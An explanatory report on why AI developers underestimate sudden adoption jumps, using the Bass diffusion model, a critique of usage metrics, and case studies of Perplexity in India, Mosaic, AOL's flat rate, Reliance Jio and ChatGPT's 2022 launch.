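# Why AI developers mispredict which releases will trigger sudden mass adoption

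## What an adoption jump is and how it is measured

An adoption jump is a rise in a product's use to far above its earlier trend within days or weeks. In artificial intelligence, a model (a trained program that produces text, images or code) can go almost unnoticed for months and then reach millions of people once its developer offers it differently, as happened with OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022.

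Adoption can jump when a product becomes free, even if the product itself has not improved. A case from India shows this with fewer complications than most. Perplexity, an American company, makes an AI search app that writes answers to questions. The app had been in Apple's store for months without ever passing ChatGPT, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity AI overtakes ChatGPT on India’s App Store*. In July 2025, the Indian telecom company Bharti Airtel offered its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity's paid version, which normally cost ₹17,000, or about $200. A day later, Perplexity ranked first among free downloads in the country, according to *Perplexity Tops App Store In India, Surpassing ChatGPT* (Kanchwala, 2025).

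### Four things that can change

Price is one of four things a developer can change at a release. Another is capability, which is what a model can do when used well, as measured by tests, regardless of who has access to it. For example, capability increases when a new model solves mathematics problems its predecessor got wrong. Airtel's offer did not increase capability, even for customers who had never seen the paid version, because anyone with ₹17,000 could already buy that version.

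The interface is how a person uses a model, such as through a chat page, a phone app or a command line. Many models first reach the public through an application programming interface, or API, which gives access through code and so mainly serves software developers. Putting a chat page in front of the same model changes only the interface. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a survey for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes a recent example, in which new personal assistants do work that their forerunner OpenClaw did only for people with a developer's skills.

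Packaging covers how a developer bundles, names and distributes a model, and which defaults it sets. For example, Motorola has sold phones with Perplexity already installed since April 2025, according to the research firm Sacra. This puts the app in front of buyers who would never have looked for it.

These changes tend to arrive together, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused the adoption. Motorola's deal also included three free months of the paid version for buyers of some phones, and the assistants that Moore describes are free as well as easier to use. The causes are hard to separate for older technologies too. In two cases, a better product was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The photocopier company Xerox developed the Alto, an early personal computer, at its research center in Palo Alto but had little commercial success with it, and Apple turned the technology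 into the Macintosh. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retells that story from the sociologist Everett Rogers and also describes August Dvorak's 1932 keyboard layout, which has never caught on although it was designed for easier typing than the standard QWERTY layout.

### The Bass model

Rogers described in 1962 how new products pass from a few adventurous buyers to everyone else. The marketing scholar Frank Bass turned the idea into an equation, which he tested on sales of eleven consumer durables, goods that a household buys once and keeps for years. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, started from the assumption that the timing of a first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. In its usual form the equation is:

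dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

N is the number of people who have adopted the product by time t, and dN/dt is the rate at which new people adopt it, say per week. M is the total number who will ever adopt, meaning everyone able and willing to use the product as it is now offered. M − N is the number who have yet to adopt. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the chance per week that one of these remaining people adopts without any influence from existing users, because of an advertisement, a news story or curiosity. The coefficient of imitation, q, is the strength of existing users' influence. The extra chance per week that comes from seeing or hearing about other people's use is q multiplied by N/M, the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted.

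If q is larger than p, adoption starts slowly, speeds up, peaks and tails off. If p is larger, new adoptions are highest in the first week and fall every week after that. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, compares this second pattern to that of blockbuster films. When q is larger and the product starts with no users, the peak comes at time ln(q/p)/(p + q). In past studies of consumer products, p averaged about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38, which puts the peak a little over six years after launch.

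Real products can take even longer to get going. *Innovation Diffusion*, a history of the field by Muller and Peres, cites a study of 31 successful American product categories. Those introduced after the Second World War took an average of six years to reach takeoff, the point where rapid growth begins. The Bass equation has no such waiting period because it assumes that people start influencing each other at once.

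None of the symbols stands for capability. A better model can raise M, p or q, but so can other changes, and an invented example shows by how much. Suppose a language model is available only through an API. One million developers could ever use it (M), and 50,000 already do (N). Let p be 0.002 a week and q 0.1 a week. Without changing the model, the developer then opens a chat page that anyone can use, which raises M to 100 million, or makes access free amid heavy press coverage, which raises p tenfold, or does both.

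| Offer | M | p | New users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| API only | 1 million | 0.002 | 6,650 |
| API, free and in the news | 1 million | 0.02 | 23,750 |
| Chat page | 100 million | 0.002 | about 205,000 |
| Chat page, free and in the news | 100 million | 0.02 | about 2 million |

The first row is (0.002 + 0.1 × 0.05) × 950,000, and the others are calculated the same way. Together the two changes multiply weekly growth about 300 times. Word of mouth contributes almost nothing to this increase at first, because the 50,000 existing users draw in about 5,000 new ones a week whether M is one million or 100 million. The immediate jump comes from the much larger number of people who arrive on their own. Word of mouth matters later, once N has grown. The higher p also brings the peak forward, from about 38 weeks after a start with no users to about 13.

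The example departs from the basic model, in which M never changes, by stopping the calculation and restarting it with a new M. Lilien and colleagues list a constant M among the model's main assumptions, but mention variants in which it depends on price. The best-known extension, from Bass, Krishnan and Jain's *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables* (1994), instead multiplies the whole rate of adoption by a factor that depends on percentage changes in price and advertising. A price cut then speeds up adoption but doesn't change M. The factor also ignores the level of the price, a limitation that Muller and Peres point out. A cut from $200 to $100 therefore has the same effect as one from $20 to $10, and cutting the price to zero has only twice the effect of halving it. This seems a poor description of a free tier, the part of a service that anyone can use without paying, because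 much of a free tier's effect comes from people who would not have paid at any price.

M is also the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. In the early weeks M − N is nearly equal to M, so weekly growth is roughly pM + qN. A small p with a large M can therefore produce the same early growth as a large p with a small M, and the two can be distinguished only once the supply of new people begins to run down. Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* that when imitation drives adoption, no unbiased method (one that is right on average) can estimate M precisely until at least two-thirds of the time to the peak has passed, even if the forecaster already knows q and the starting rate of growth.

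The wait is shorter when p is large relative to q. The forecaster needs on the order of M^(2/3) adopters, which is about 215,000 for 100 million people. In the example, that many would arrive within a week or so of the chat page opening, so the size of the audience might become clear quite soon after such a launch. Before the launch, the developer has data on 50,000 programmers, whose behavior gives little hint of the other 99 million people.

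The basic Bass model also assumes that people who adopt never leave, which is reasonable for refrigerators but much less so for apps, including AI products. Muller and Peres note that most research on the spread of services has made the same simplification. Langrené and colleagues describe a version that subtracts a fixed share of N in each period to account for departures. If 27% of users quit every week in the example's last row, growth would stop at 10 million users, a tenth of M, even though 2.7 million people would still be joining or rejoining every week.

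### What the measures count

For safety, the relevant quantity is exposure, meaning how many people a system reaches, how often they use it and what they use it for. Nobody measures this directly. Companies and analysts publish a few proxy metrics instead, and the same launch can look major or minor depending on which metric news headlines report.

Sign-ups are the total number of accounts people have created. This total never falls, one person can open several accounts, and someone who tried the service once counts as much as someone who uses it every day. In the example with departures, sign-ups would keep rising long after the number of users had stopped growing.

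Downloads count the copies of an app that people get from an app store. They exclude people who use the website instead and copies preinstalled on phones, and many downloaded apps are never opened. Percentage growth can also mislead because it hides differences in size. In the second quarter of 2025, before the Airtel offer, Perplexity's downloads in India rose 600% from a year earlier and ChatGPT's rose 587%, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported by The American Bazaar. But Perplexity had 2.8 million downloads and ChatGPT had 46.7 million.

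App-store rank is the measure that gets news coverage, and probably the weakest. It compares apps only within one country and one store, so while Perplexity led Apple's Indian chart, ChatGPT still led Google's. Apple and Google keep their formulas secret. Developers who spoke to the journalist David Pierce believe that Apple's chart follows roughly the last 24 hours of downloads. Apptopia, a firm that sells estimates of app use, says in *App store rank explained* that time spent in the app also counts, and that the stores average over four to seven days. On either account, a fast-growing app can outrank a much larger one. One developer estimated that reaching first place in the United States takes only about 200,000 downloads in a day. In *The biggest app in the whole wide world*, Pierce found that 568 apps had topped the American free iPhone chart since 2012. Of these, 478 held first place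 for ten days or fewer, including 130 that held it for a single day.

An app's rank can also change when no product has changed. On February 28, 2026, the day after OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, people removed the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate. The backlash made Claude, Anthropic's rival app, the top free iPhone app, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). In the Bass model, the news raised Claude's p, the rate of adoption due to outside influences.

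Web visits count arrivals at a site, so one person who returns ten times a day adds ten visits. They miss use through phone apps, desktop programs and assistants inside messaging services. Active users come closer to a count of people. Weekly active users are the accounts or people that use a service at least once in a week, and monthly active users are those that use it at least once in a month. The monthly figure is always larger, which matters when one company publishes weekly users and its competitor publishes monthly users. The billion in TechSpot's headline is Sensor Tower's estimate of monthly users of the ChatGPT app, and it excludes people who only use the website. A monthly count also treats someone who asked one question the same as someone who works with the system all day. Moore writes that nearly half of consumers in the United States say they use AI, and a quarter use it daily.

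Moore's comparison of ChatGPT with Claude shows how much the choice of measure matters. In August 2026, ChatGPT had an estimated 6 times as many web visits as Claude, about 14 times as many monthly users on phones, and about 3 times as many paying subscribers among American consumers.

Retention is the share of a given week's new users who still use the product some weeks later. It is the best check on whether a jump was more than curiosity, provided that analysts track those new users separately. An average over all users can mask the loss of new ones if existing users stay. People who join in a rush seem to leave quickly. The managing director of BeReal, a photo-sharing app that spent 67 days at number one, told Pierce that such users often try an app for a day or two and then leave.

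Revenue comes from few people. According to Moore, 4.5% of American consumers have a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini, and the top tenth of spenders account for about half of all spending. A free tier could therefore double a system's number of users while barely changing its revenue. Repackaging alone can also raise subscriber counts, as it did when Google moved existing paying customers onto its AI plan.

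### Five questions for each case

Because these measures are so uneven, cases are comparable only if each account covers what was available before the release, what changed, what the developer expected, what happened and by which measure, and whether use lasted.

The first two questions separate a jump that followed a real gain in capability from one that followed a new interface, package or price. The third, what the developer expected, is the hardest to answer well. A plan, public statement or order for server capacity made before the launch is good evidence. A founder's later recollection of being astonished is weaker evidence, because the founder may exaggerate the surprise to tell a better story.

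The answers are mixed for Perplexity in India. The same paid product was already on sale, but the price and packaging changed, since customers claimed the offer through Airtel's own app. A company that offers a year's subscription to 360 million people presumably expects many takers, so this was a jump without much of a misprediction. The effect on app-store rank was immediate, but it is less clear whether use lasted. The offer closed to new customers in January 2026, and the first free years ran out that summer. Sacra reports that Perplexity's Indian revenue from app purchases and subscriptions was roughly 60% higher between February and mid-August than while the offer was open. Some of that money came from people who chose to keep paying, but some may have come from automatic renewals, and the figures do not separate the two.

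## Two earlier cases: the web in 1993 and flat-rate internet access in 1996

Perplexity's free year in India ended too recently for anyone to know how many of its users will stay. Enough time has passed to know this for two cases from the 1990s. In 1993, a new browser brought people to the World Wide Web, which was already more than two years old. In December 1996, America Online (AOL) replaced its hourly charges with a flat monthly price, and within weeks its members were spending about twice as much time online.

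### What Mosaic changed

Tim Berners-Lee, a computer scientist at the European physics laboratory CERN, proposed the web in 1989 and had it working by December 1990, according to Scientific American's *The World Wide Web Became Free 20 Years Ago Today*. To read a page, people needed a browser, a program that fetches and displays pages. Several browsers existed by early 1993. CERN may have preferred ViolaWWW, by the programmer Pei-Yuan Wei, according to Cybercultural's *1993*.

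Mosaic came from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research institute at the University of Illinois. One of its programmers, Marc Andreessen, announced an early version on January 23, 1993. *NCSA X Mosaic 0.5 released* (Andreessen, 1993) listed three makes of Unix workstation on which it worked, all made for laboratories rather than homes. But Andreessen also supplied binaries, ready-to-run copies that users could download, so they didn't have to build the program from its source code, which took some skill.

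A month later, *proposed new tag* (Andreessen, 1993) suggested a way to put pictures inside a page. The page's author would write a short code containing a picture's address, and the browser would fetch the picture and place it at that point in the text. The picture could also work as a link. Until then, browsers generally opened a picture in a separate window, if they could show it at all. NCSA released Mosaic 1.0 on April 21, and versions for Windows and Macintosh followed later in the year.

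Existing pages had the same text and links in Mosaic as in older browsers. Mosaic improved the interface, and its packaging let people get started without the programmer's help or expensive workstation they had needed before.

### How fast the web grew

Matthew Gray, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that followed links around the web and counted the sites it found. *Web Growth Summary* (Gray, 1996) lists those counts alongside traffic statistics from NSFNET, the internet's main trunk network until 1995. It also includes traffic for Gopher, a rival system that was more popular than the web at the time.

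| Month | Websites | Share of sites ending in .com | Web's share of traffic | Gopher's share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 130 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| December 1993 | 623 | 4.6% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| June 1994 | 2,738 | 13.5% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| December 1994 | 10,022 | 18.3% | 16.0% | 3.6% |

In the second half of 1993, the number of sites doubled in less than three months. Daily requests to NCSA's web server rose from almost 100,000 in June to almost 400,000 in October, according to a November 1993 press report reproduced in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet in 1993*.

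Histories of the internet often give a much larger number. The University of Chicago's course timeline, *World Wide Web*, puts the growth of web traffic in 1993 at 341,634%, compared with 997% for Gopher. The web's figure is so high mainly because the web had almost no traffic at the start of the year. It still carried less traffic than Gopher at the end of the year.

The web's rise was also slower than the jumps AI companies now see. In *Success story*, written a couple of years later, Frank Stajano, a researcher in Cambridge, England, recalled that only a small circle of insiders knew of the web around Christmas 1993, but that a year after that it was the most fashionable subject in popular computing magazines. The rise took months, so it fits the definition of an adoption jump only loosely. One reason it wasn't faster is that Mosaic was useful only to people who already had an internet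 connection. The November 1993 press report estimated that there were 15 million internet users worldwide. In the Bass model, that number was the upper limit on M, the total number of people who could adopt, however good the browser was.

### Gopher's licence fee

Gopher had also won its users through an easier interface. A small group of programmers at the University of Minnesota created it in 1991, as MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016) recounts. It presented the internet as menus whose items led to other menus or to documents. Lee's *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?* reports that newspapers praised it as easier to use than FTP, an older method of copying files between computers. MN Computing History's *Gopher Protocol* counts 6,958 Gopher servers at the peak.

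In February 1993, the University of Minnesota announced that it would charge some Gopher users, chiefly commercial ones, licence fees. Many in the Gopher community saw this as a betrayal. On April 30, nine days after the release of Mosaic 1.0, CERN put the web's technology into the public domain, so that anyone could use it without paying or asking permission. Historians of the web disagree about why. Cybercultural presents the decision mainly as a response to Gopher's fees, whereas Berners-Lee's co-author writes in the Scientific American article that the main threat was NCSA, which seemed to be trying to take control of the web through Mosaic.

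According to a summary by the online dictionary VDict, Berners-Lee argued in his memoir, *Weaving the Web*, that the fee did more damage to Gopher than any technical weakness. He was close to the events, but he had also invented the web, Gopher's competitor.

The traffic figures give his argument little support for the first year. Gopher's share of NSFNET traffic nearly doubled in the second half of 1993 and was higher still in June 1994, sixteen months after the university announced the fee. If many users left in protest, new ones more than replaced them. However, some of the Gopher traffic came from people using Mosaic, a web browser that could also open Gopher menus, and Berners-Lee pointed out in *Latest NSFnet trends* that nobody knew how much. *PS chart*, a similar count, warns that it relied on samples and missed servers with unusual settings.

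The scarcity of commercial sites on the early web is also evidence against the fee as the main cause. In June 1993, only 1.5% of websites had addresses ending in .com, and a year later the share was still under 14%. A fee aimed at companies could not have pushed many of the other site owners from Gopher to the web, although some may have feared that the university would charge them next. By January 1996, half of all websites were .com sites, so free use of the web probably mattered much more.

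The case for the interface is stronger. John Levine, who co-wrote *Internet for Dummies*, joined a mailing-list discussion of the MinnPost article. In *The Rise and Fall of the Gopher Protocol*, Levine (2016) recalled that the Gopher chapter of his 1993 edition was twice as long as the web chapter because Gopher had far more material. He added that a Gopher server was vastly easier to set up. The web overtook Gopher despite both disadvantages. One plausible reason, from the message he was answering, is that a web page could offer something to read at every click, while a Gopher user had to go through a chain of menus to reach any content. Gopher could also deliver pictures and video, but only as separate items.

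Licensing could still have had an effect that doesn't show in the traffic figures, by discouraging companies from building on Gopher. In a technical summary that Living Internet quotes, Andreessen also set conditions for Mosaic, offering it free for companies' internal use but requiring a licence to modify or redistribute it commercially. But nobody owned the web, so a company that disliked those terms could write a competing browser. Gopher, by contrast, depended on one university for both its software and its reputation.

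Mosaic's interface seems to explain most of the growth up to mid-1994, while free licensing explains more of why companies later built on the web. The two causes are impossible to separate fully because Mosaic 1.0 and CERN's licensing decision came so close together.

Of the five questions, only the one about what the developers expected lacks a good answer. Andreessen's joke that he was releasing his first version "By the power vested in me by nobody in particular" doesn't show what he expected. The best evidence comes from that autumn, when NCSA officials told the press that they might have to take a $15 million supercomputer off scientific work to answer web requests. They had evidently not planned for so many. Use clearly lasted. By March 1995, just before NSFNET stopped running the trunk network, the web accounted for 23.9% of its traffic and Gopher for 2.5%.

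### America Online's flat rate

The developer's expectations are much clearer in AOL's case, because the company had to explain its mistake to investors and state governments. AOL offered email, news, chat rooms and access to the web. Members connected through a modem, a device that sends data over a phone line, and each call tied up a modem at the other end for as long as it lasted.

AOL's standard price had been $9.95 a month for five hours, plus $2.95 for each extra hour. In July 1996, AOL added an optional plan with 20 hours for $19.95, according to America Online's *Form 10-K* (1996), its annual report to investors. From December 1, it offered unlimited use for $19.95 and charged less to members who paid a year or two in advance.

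Many members paid more under the flat price. The average member was online for about seven hours a month, which cost about $16 under the old standard plan. The flat price was cheaper only for people who used more than about 8.4 hours. But extra hours, which used to cost $2.95 each, were now free.

AOL also moved members to the new plan automatically unless they asked to keep the old one. CNNfn's *AOL pricing draws fire* (1996) reported complaints that the company's letter mentioned this only well down the page. AOL told investors on a conference call that it wanted to limit the number of customers who would have to phone in, according to Wettlaufer's *Fool Conference Call Synopsis* (1996). Two-thirds of subscribers stayed within five hours, according to a May 1996 press item in a collection at Columbia University. The automatic switch doubled these subscribers' monthly bill and gave them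 a reason to use what they had paid for.

AT&T had already announced unlimited access at the same $19.95 price for its own internet service early in 1996, and Time reported that AOL's share price fell 15% that week. AOL was following its competitors, so it could have known that the price was attractive.

### What AOL expected and what happened

AOL had expected use to rise by about 50%, a spokesman, Matthew Nerzig, told the Harvard student newspaper (Krendl, *AMERICA OFF-line*). Members had been connected for an average of 46 million hours a month from July to September, so a 50% rise would have meant 69 million. They spent 102 million hours online in December and 125 million in January. *Fool Conference Call Synopsis* (Wettlaufer, 1997), which covered the company's next call with investors, reported that AOL had planned for 800,000 new members in the last quarter of 1996 and got 1.24 million,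 exceeding its forecast by a similar proportion.

To prepare, the company added about 60,000 modems in the second half of 1996, hired about 200 people for its call centers, and warned members to expect some congestion. The number of people who could be connected at once rose from 146,000 in September to about 250,000 in December, an increase of about 70%. This was more than enough for the forecast demand, but total hours online in January were about 170% above the monthly average for July to September.

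Most of that increase came from people who were already members. Membership grew by only 19% during the quarter, so the average member must have used AOL more than twice as much as before. Anyone who followed only headlines about subscriber numbers would have missed most of the increase.

The price change was one of several causes. AOL told investors that growth had sped up in October, more than a month before the new price took effect. It credited new software, heavier marketing and anticipation of the change, which it announced at the end of that month. These factors explain some of the new members, but they explain the extra hours less well, because average use had risen only from 6.45 to 6.95 hours a month over the summer before the price change.

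AOL told investors that its price tests, including the 20-hour plan, had shown that members would like a flat rate but had not indicated such a surge. The 20-hour plan was a poor guide to unlimited use. Members had to choose it, so it mostly showed how heavy users behaved, and they still had to track their time to avoid going over 20 hours. In December, AOL removed the limit for millions of people at once, including many who had never used more than five hours.

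### Busy signals and refunds

Members who phoned in now often got a busy signal. The Independent reported AOL's admission that its network could serve only 3.5% of subscribers at any one time. One member who tutored schoolchildren over AOL told Krendl that students who got through stayed on for a very long time. Congestion probably led members to stay connected, which made it worse, because anyone who hung up risked a long wait to get back in.

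At first AOL refused to give refunds. It argued in January that most customers had received a tremendous price cut, Tech Monitor reported. This was true of the price per hour, but light users were paying $10 more a month unless they had opted out. State attorneys general then threatened to sue. In late January, AOL settled with 37 states, according to *Overloaded Aol Offers Users Refunds*, a Los Angeles Times story in The Spokesman-Review, though other reports say 36.

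The refunds covered December and January and were largest for people who had barely been able to connect. Subscribers who had used the service for less than two hours in a month could get all their money back, those with two to eight hours could get half, and those with eight to fifteen hours a quarter. They could also choose a free month instead. A subscriber on the $19.95 plan could claim at most $39.90 for the two months, according to WRAL's *AG Announces Agreement with AOL*. AOL set aside about $24 million, assuming that roughly a million people would ask for refunds. It also agreed to stop nearly all advertising in February and to make cancelling easier.

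AOL was already spending $350 million on its network, and it rented another 50,000 modems to fix the problem faster. It also held membership at about 8 million while it caught up. Members still used the service for an average of 124 million hours a month from January to March, compared with 52 million just before flat-rate pricing began. Many people got busy signals that winter, and cancellations rose in January, but by April the share of members who stayed was the highest in a year, according to America Online (1997). By then, more than 80% of members were on the standard flat-rate plan.

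AOL's chief executive, Steve Case, has described the surge differently at different times. In January 1997, he wrote to members that "we seriously underestimated the surge in demand that actually occurred." In 2025, he emailed the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, who had asked about AOL's history, that flat-rate pricing had "no surprise" propelled AOL's growth (Cerf, 2025, *AOL in perspective*). Both statements can be true, because AOL expected growth but was wrong about how much. Founders' memories can understate surprise as well as exaggerate it, and a historian who had only the 2025 email would probably conclude that AOL had seen the surge coming.

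### Reliance Jio and planning for a surge

Twenty years after AOL introduced flat-rate access, the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio planned for very heavy use from the start. Jio, owned by the conglomerate Reliance Industries, opened to the public on September 5, 2016. Until the end of the year, customers got free calls, texts and up to 4 gigabytes of data a day, according to Tomás in *A month after launch, Reliance Jio has 16 million mobile subs*.

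Jio had already spent months testing how people would behave at that price. From December 2015, it gave employees and partners free, unlimited data. By mid-2016 the trial had 1.5 million users, who averaged 26 gigabytes a month, according to *Reliance Jio's high traffic levels can teach MNOs around the globe*, by the consulting firm Analysys Mason. The firm treats that average as an upper limit for ordinary customers, partly because the trial network was uncrowded and some people probably used their phones to connect other devices. Jio's trial was therefore more likely to overestimate use than to underestimate it, as AOL's tests had, and overestimating is the safer error for a company deciding how much to build.

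Jio also built its network for a very large number of customers. A few months after the launch, it had more than 90,000 towers and room for 100 million users, and Jio planned to raise that capacity to 250 million, according to the research firm TeleGeography. Sixteen million people joined in the first month. Jio passed 50 million users after 83 days, according to TelecomTalk's *Reliance Jio to Complete 10 Years*, but that was only half of the network's capacity.

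Jio's data speeds still dropped sharply within weeks of the launch, and more than 75% of call attempts to some rival networks failed, according to TelecomLead's *How Jio 4G becoming the darling of mobile users, despite crisis*. India's limit for such failures was 0.5%. Jio blamed its rivals for providing too few connections between their networks and its own. If Jio was right, the surge overloaded connections that it could not expand by itself.

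TeleGeography's *The Jio Effect* notes that many people also kept their old provider and treated Jio as a free extra. When free service ended, growth slowed from 12 million new users in February 2017 to 4 million in April. The slowdown did not last, and by mid-2026 Jio had 533 million subscribers.

Jio had advantages that AOL lacked. Its parent company could pay for the network long before customers paid for the service, and Jio could choose when to open. AOL was losing members to cheaper rivals and moved millions of existing customers to the new price at once. Still, AOL could have given a few thousand ordinary members unlimited use for a month or two before December. That trial would probably have shown most of the increase in hours per member. AOL would have learned much less about how many new people would join. Jio could not learn this from its own trial either, so it built far more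 capacity than it needed at first.

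## ChatGPT in November 2022

OpenAI shared its prototype of ChatGPT with about 50 friends and family members, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Jio's trial, by comparison, had 1.5 million users before the network opened to the public. OpenAI opened the chatbot to everyone on November 30, 2022, and a surge in users in Japan crashed the site within hours. More than a million people tried it within five days, although developers had been paying for much the same technology for almost a year.

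### The models before ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and sold access to it through an API. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalled that GPT-3 did fine but not great, and that copywriting was the only field in which customers managed to build a real business on it.

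One of those customers was Jasper, which sold writing software to marketers. Dastin, Hu and Dave (2022), in *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024*, reported that Jasper was on track for about $80 million in revenue that year. OpenAI's own 2022 revenue was $28 million, according to Fortune (2023). If both figures are right, Jasper was earning almost three times as much as OpenAI by selling a convenient interface built on OpenAI's technology.

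Another hint came from the Playground, a web page where developers could try out a model before building on it. Altman said some of them used it just to chat about whatever interested them. OpenAI had talked about making a chatbot even before it opened the API, but had not thought its models were good enough.

By early 2022, OpenAI had finished training an improved series of models called GPT-3.5. It also sold access to these models through its API and built ChatGPT from one of them.

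### What dialogue training changed

OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a GPT-3.5 model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, was nearly the same as the one OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions. OpenAI (2022) described the method in the blog post announcing ChatGPT's launch.

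First, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples, converted into dialogue, and trained the chatbot to imitate them. Trainers then chatted with it, and OpenAI picked some of its replies at random, generated several alternatives to each, and asked the trainers to rank them. It used the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to score replies by how much people would like them. Finally, a learning algorithm adjusted the chatbot so that its replies scored higher. OpenAI went through this process several times.

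ChatGPT differed from InstructGPT mainly in its data. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for making AI do what its users want, said in an interview for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that some of the new training was specific to conversation. For example, the chatbot was supposed to ask a follow-up question if a request was unclear, and to avoid claiming abilities it lacked. The training only partly worked. OpenAI admitted in its blog post that the model usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant.

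Even so, users no longer had to get a request right the first time. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, told Heaven that the new model more readily inferred what people wanted, and that they could get it by going back and forth. But he also said that its raw capabilities on standard benchmarks were not substantially different from those of the earlier models. Leike agreed that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable, and pointed out that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

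Neither of them gave any scores. Developers usually have a reason to exaggerate a new model's abilities, which makes these modest statements more believable. But modesty also suited the company. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a reprint of a February 2023 New York Times column, reports that Altman was trying to calm the excitement at the time, partly because he feared a regulatory backlash.

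### A chatbot that OpenAI almost shelved

Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, writes that OpenAI began building the chatbot in early 2022, mainly to improve its language models through constant feedback from conversations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that beta testers did not take to it as the company had hoped and weren't sure what they were supposed to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right data to train them.

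The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI decided that fall to shelve the general chatbot. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman said.

Others on the team remember the tests more favorably. Schulman told Heaven that beta testers had a positive impression, and Liam Fedus, another researcher, said the private trial had given the team some confidence. Fedus also told The Verge that about 10% of the 50 friends and relatives, or only about five people, used the prototype every day. Two of those five, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

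These accounts are compatible, since most of the testers may have been lukewarm while a few could hardly stop using ChatGPT. A product that a tenth of people use daily can become enormous if it is open to hundreds of millions. But a group of 50 was far too small, and too close to the company, to show whether the same share of the public would use it as heavily.

In mid-November, OpenAI's executives changed their minds and gave staff about two weeks to release the chatbot. They had planned to launch GPT-4, a much stronger model that was nearly ready, in early 2023 along with some chatbots. According to the New York Times column, some of them now worried that a competitor would release a chatbot first. They also thought that releasing an older model would get them feedback for improving GPT-4.

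Altman gave Stratechery a different reason in 2025. He said he had feared that releasing GPT-4 and a chat interface together would startle people too much, so he wanted to release the interface first with the weaker model. If that was his reasoning at the time, OpenAI deliberately introduced the new interface before the more capable model. However, the reports from early 2023 mention competitors and feedback, but not this reason. It is also unclear who made the decision. Altman says he did, while Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote.

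OpenAI changed the interface, price and presentation at the same time. Anyone who opened an account could type into a chat page for free. The company had planned to call it "Chat with GPT-3.5" but shortened the name at the last moment. It called the chatbot a "research preview" to keep expectations low.

### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). The Verge describes an internal Slack poll in which most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000. One person suggested a million, and colleagues replied that this was wildly optimistic. There may have been two polls, or people may remember one poll differently. Either way, almost everyone guessed too low by a factor of at least ten.

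| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the first week, highest bet | 100,000 | more than 1 million in five days |
| Users, most guesses on Slack | 10,000 to 50,000 | more than 1 million in five days |
| Revenue in 2023 | $200 million | $700 million from ChatGPT alone |
| Revenue in 2024 | $1 billion | $3.7 billion |

OpenAI's behavior before the launch supports these stories of surprise. Nick Turley, who managed ChatGPT, told The Verge he would never have released it just before a holiday week if he had known it would be so popular. According to the journalist Witt, Turley expected it to last about a month, after which the company would close it and use what it had learned to build the real product. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. The servers ran out of capacity on the first day.

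Altman was more optimistic than most of his staff, but ChatGPT's success still surprised him. In January 2023 he told an audience of investors that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything" (about a tenth as much). He was recalling his expectations after the fact, but only six weeks after the launch. In 2025 he told Stratechery that many people at OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to flop, and that he had expected it to do well, though nowhere near as well as it did.

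He said his staff were so pessimistic because they had spent a few months using GPT-4, which finished training around August 2022, and no longer thought GPT-3.5 was very good. The New York Times column supports this explanation, reporting in February 2023 that some employees had become desensitized by daily exposure to the latest systems and thought a chatbot with an older model might seem boring. Most of the public had never used a language model, so they had nothing better to compare the chatbot with.

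The record of other chatbots also made low expectations reasonable. Meta's BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta withdrew another system, Galactica, after three days because it gave false answers. OpenAI's own demonstration of a chatbot at a Microsoft conference that year had attracted almost no interest.

### The revenue forecasts

OpenAI told investors that it expected $200 million in revenue in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, but it may have made or revised these forecasts after it knew that ChatGPT had reached a million users. Dastin and colleagues published the forecasts on December 15, 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and said only that they came from a recent pitch to investors. Kahn, who saw the company's documents a month later, writes that OpenAI was counting on ChatGPT to attract customers.

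These forecasts were still much too low. ChatGPT brought in $700 million in 2023, according to a New York Times report quoted by Willison (2024). According to the same report, OpenAI's monthly revenue was $300 million in August 2024, 18 times its level at the beginning of 2023. That implies revenue of about $17 million a month at the beginning of 2023, or $200 million a year, so OpenAI would have met its 2023 forecast with almost no revenue growth during the year.

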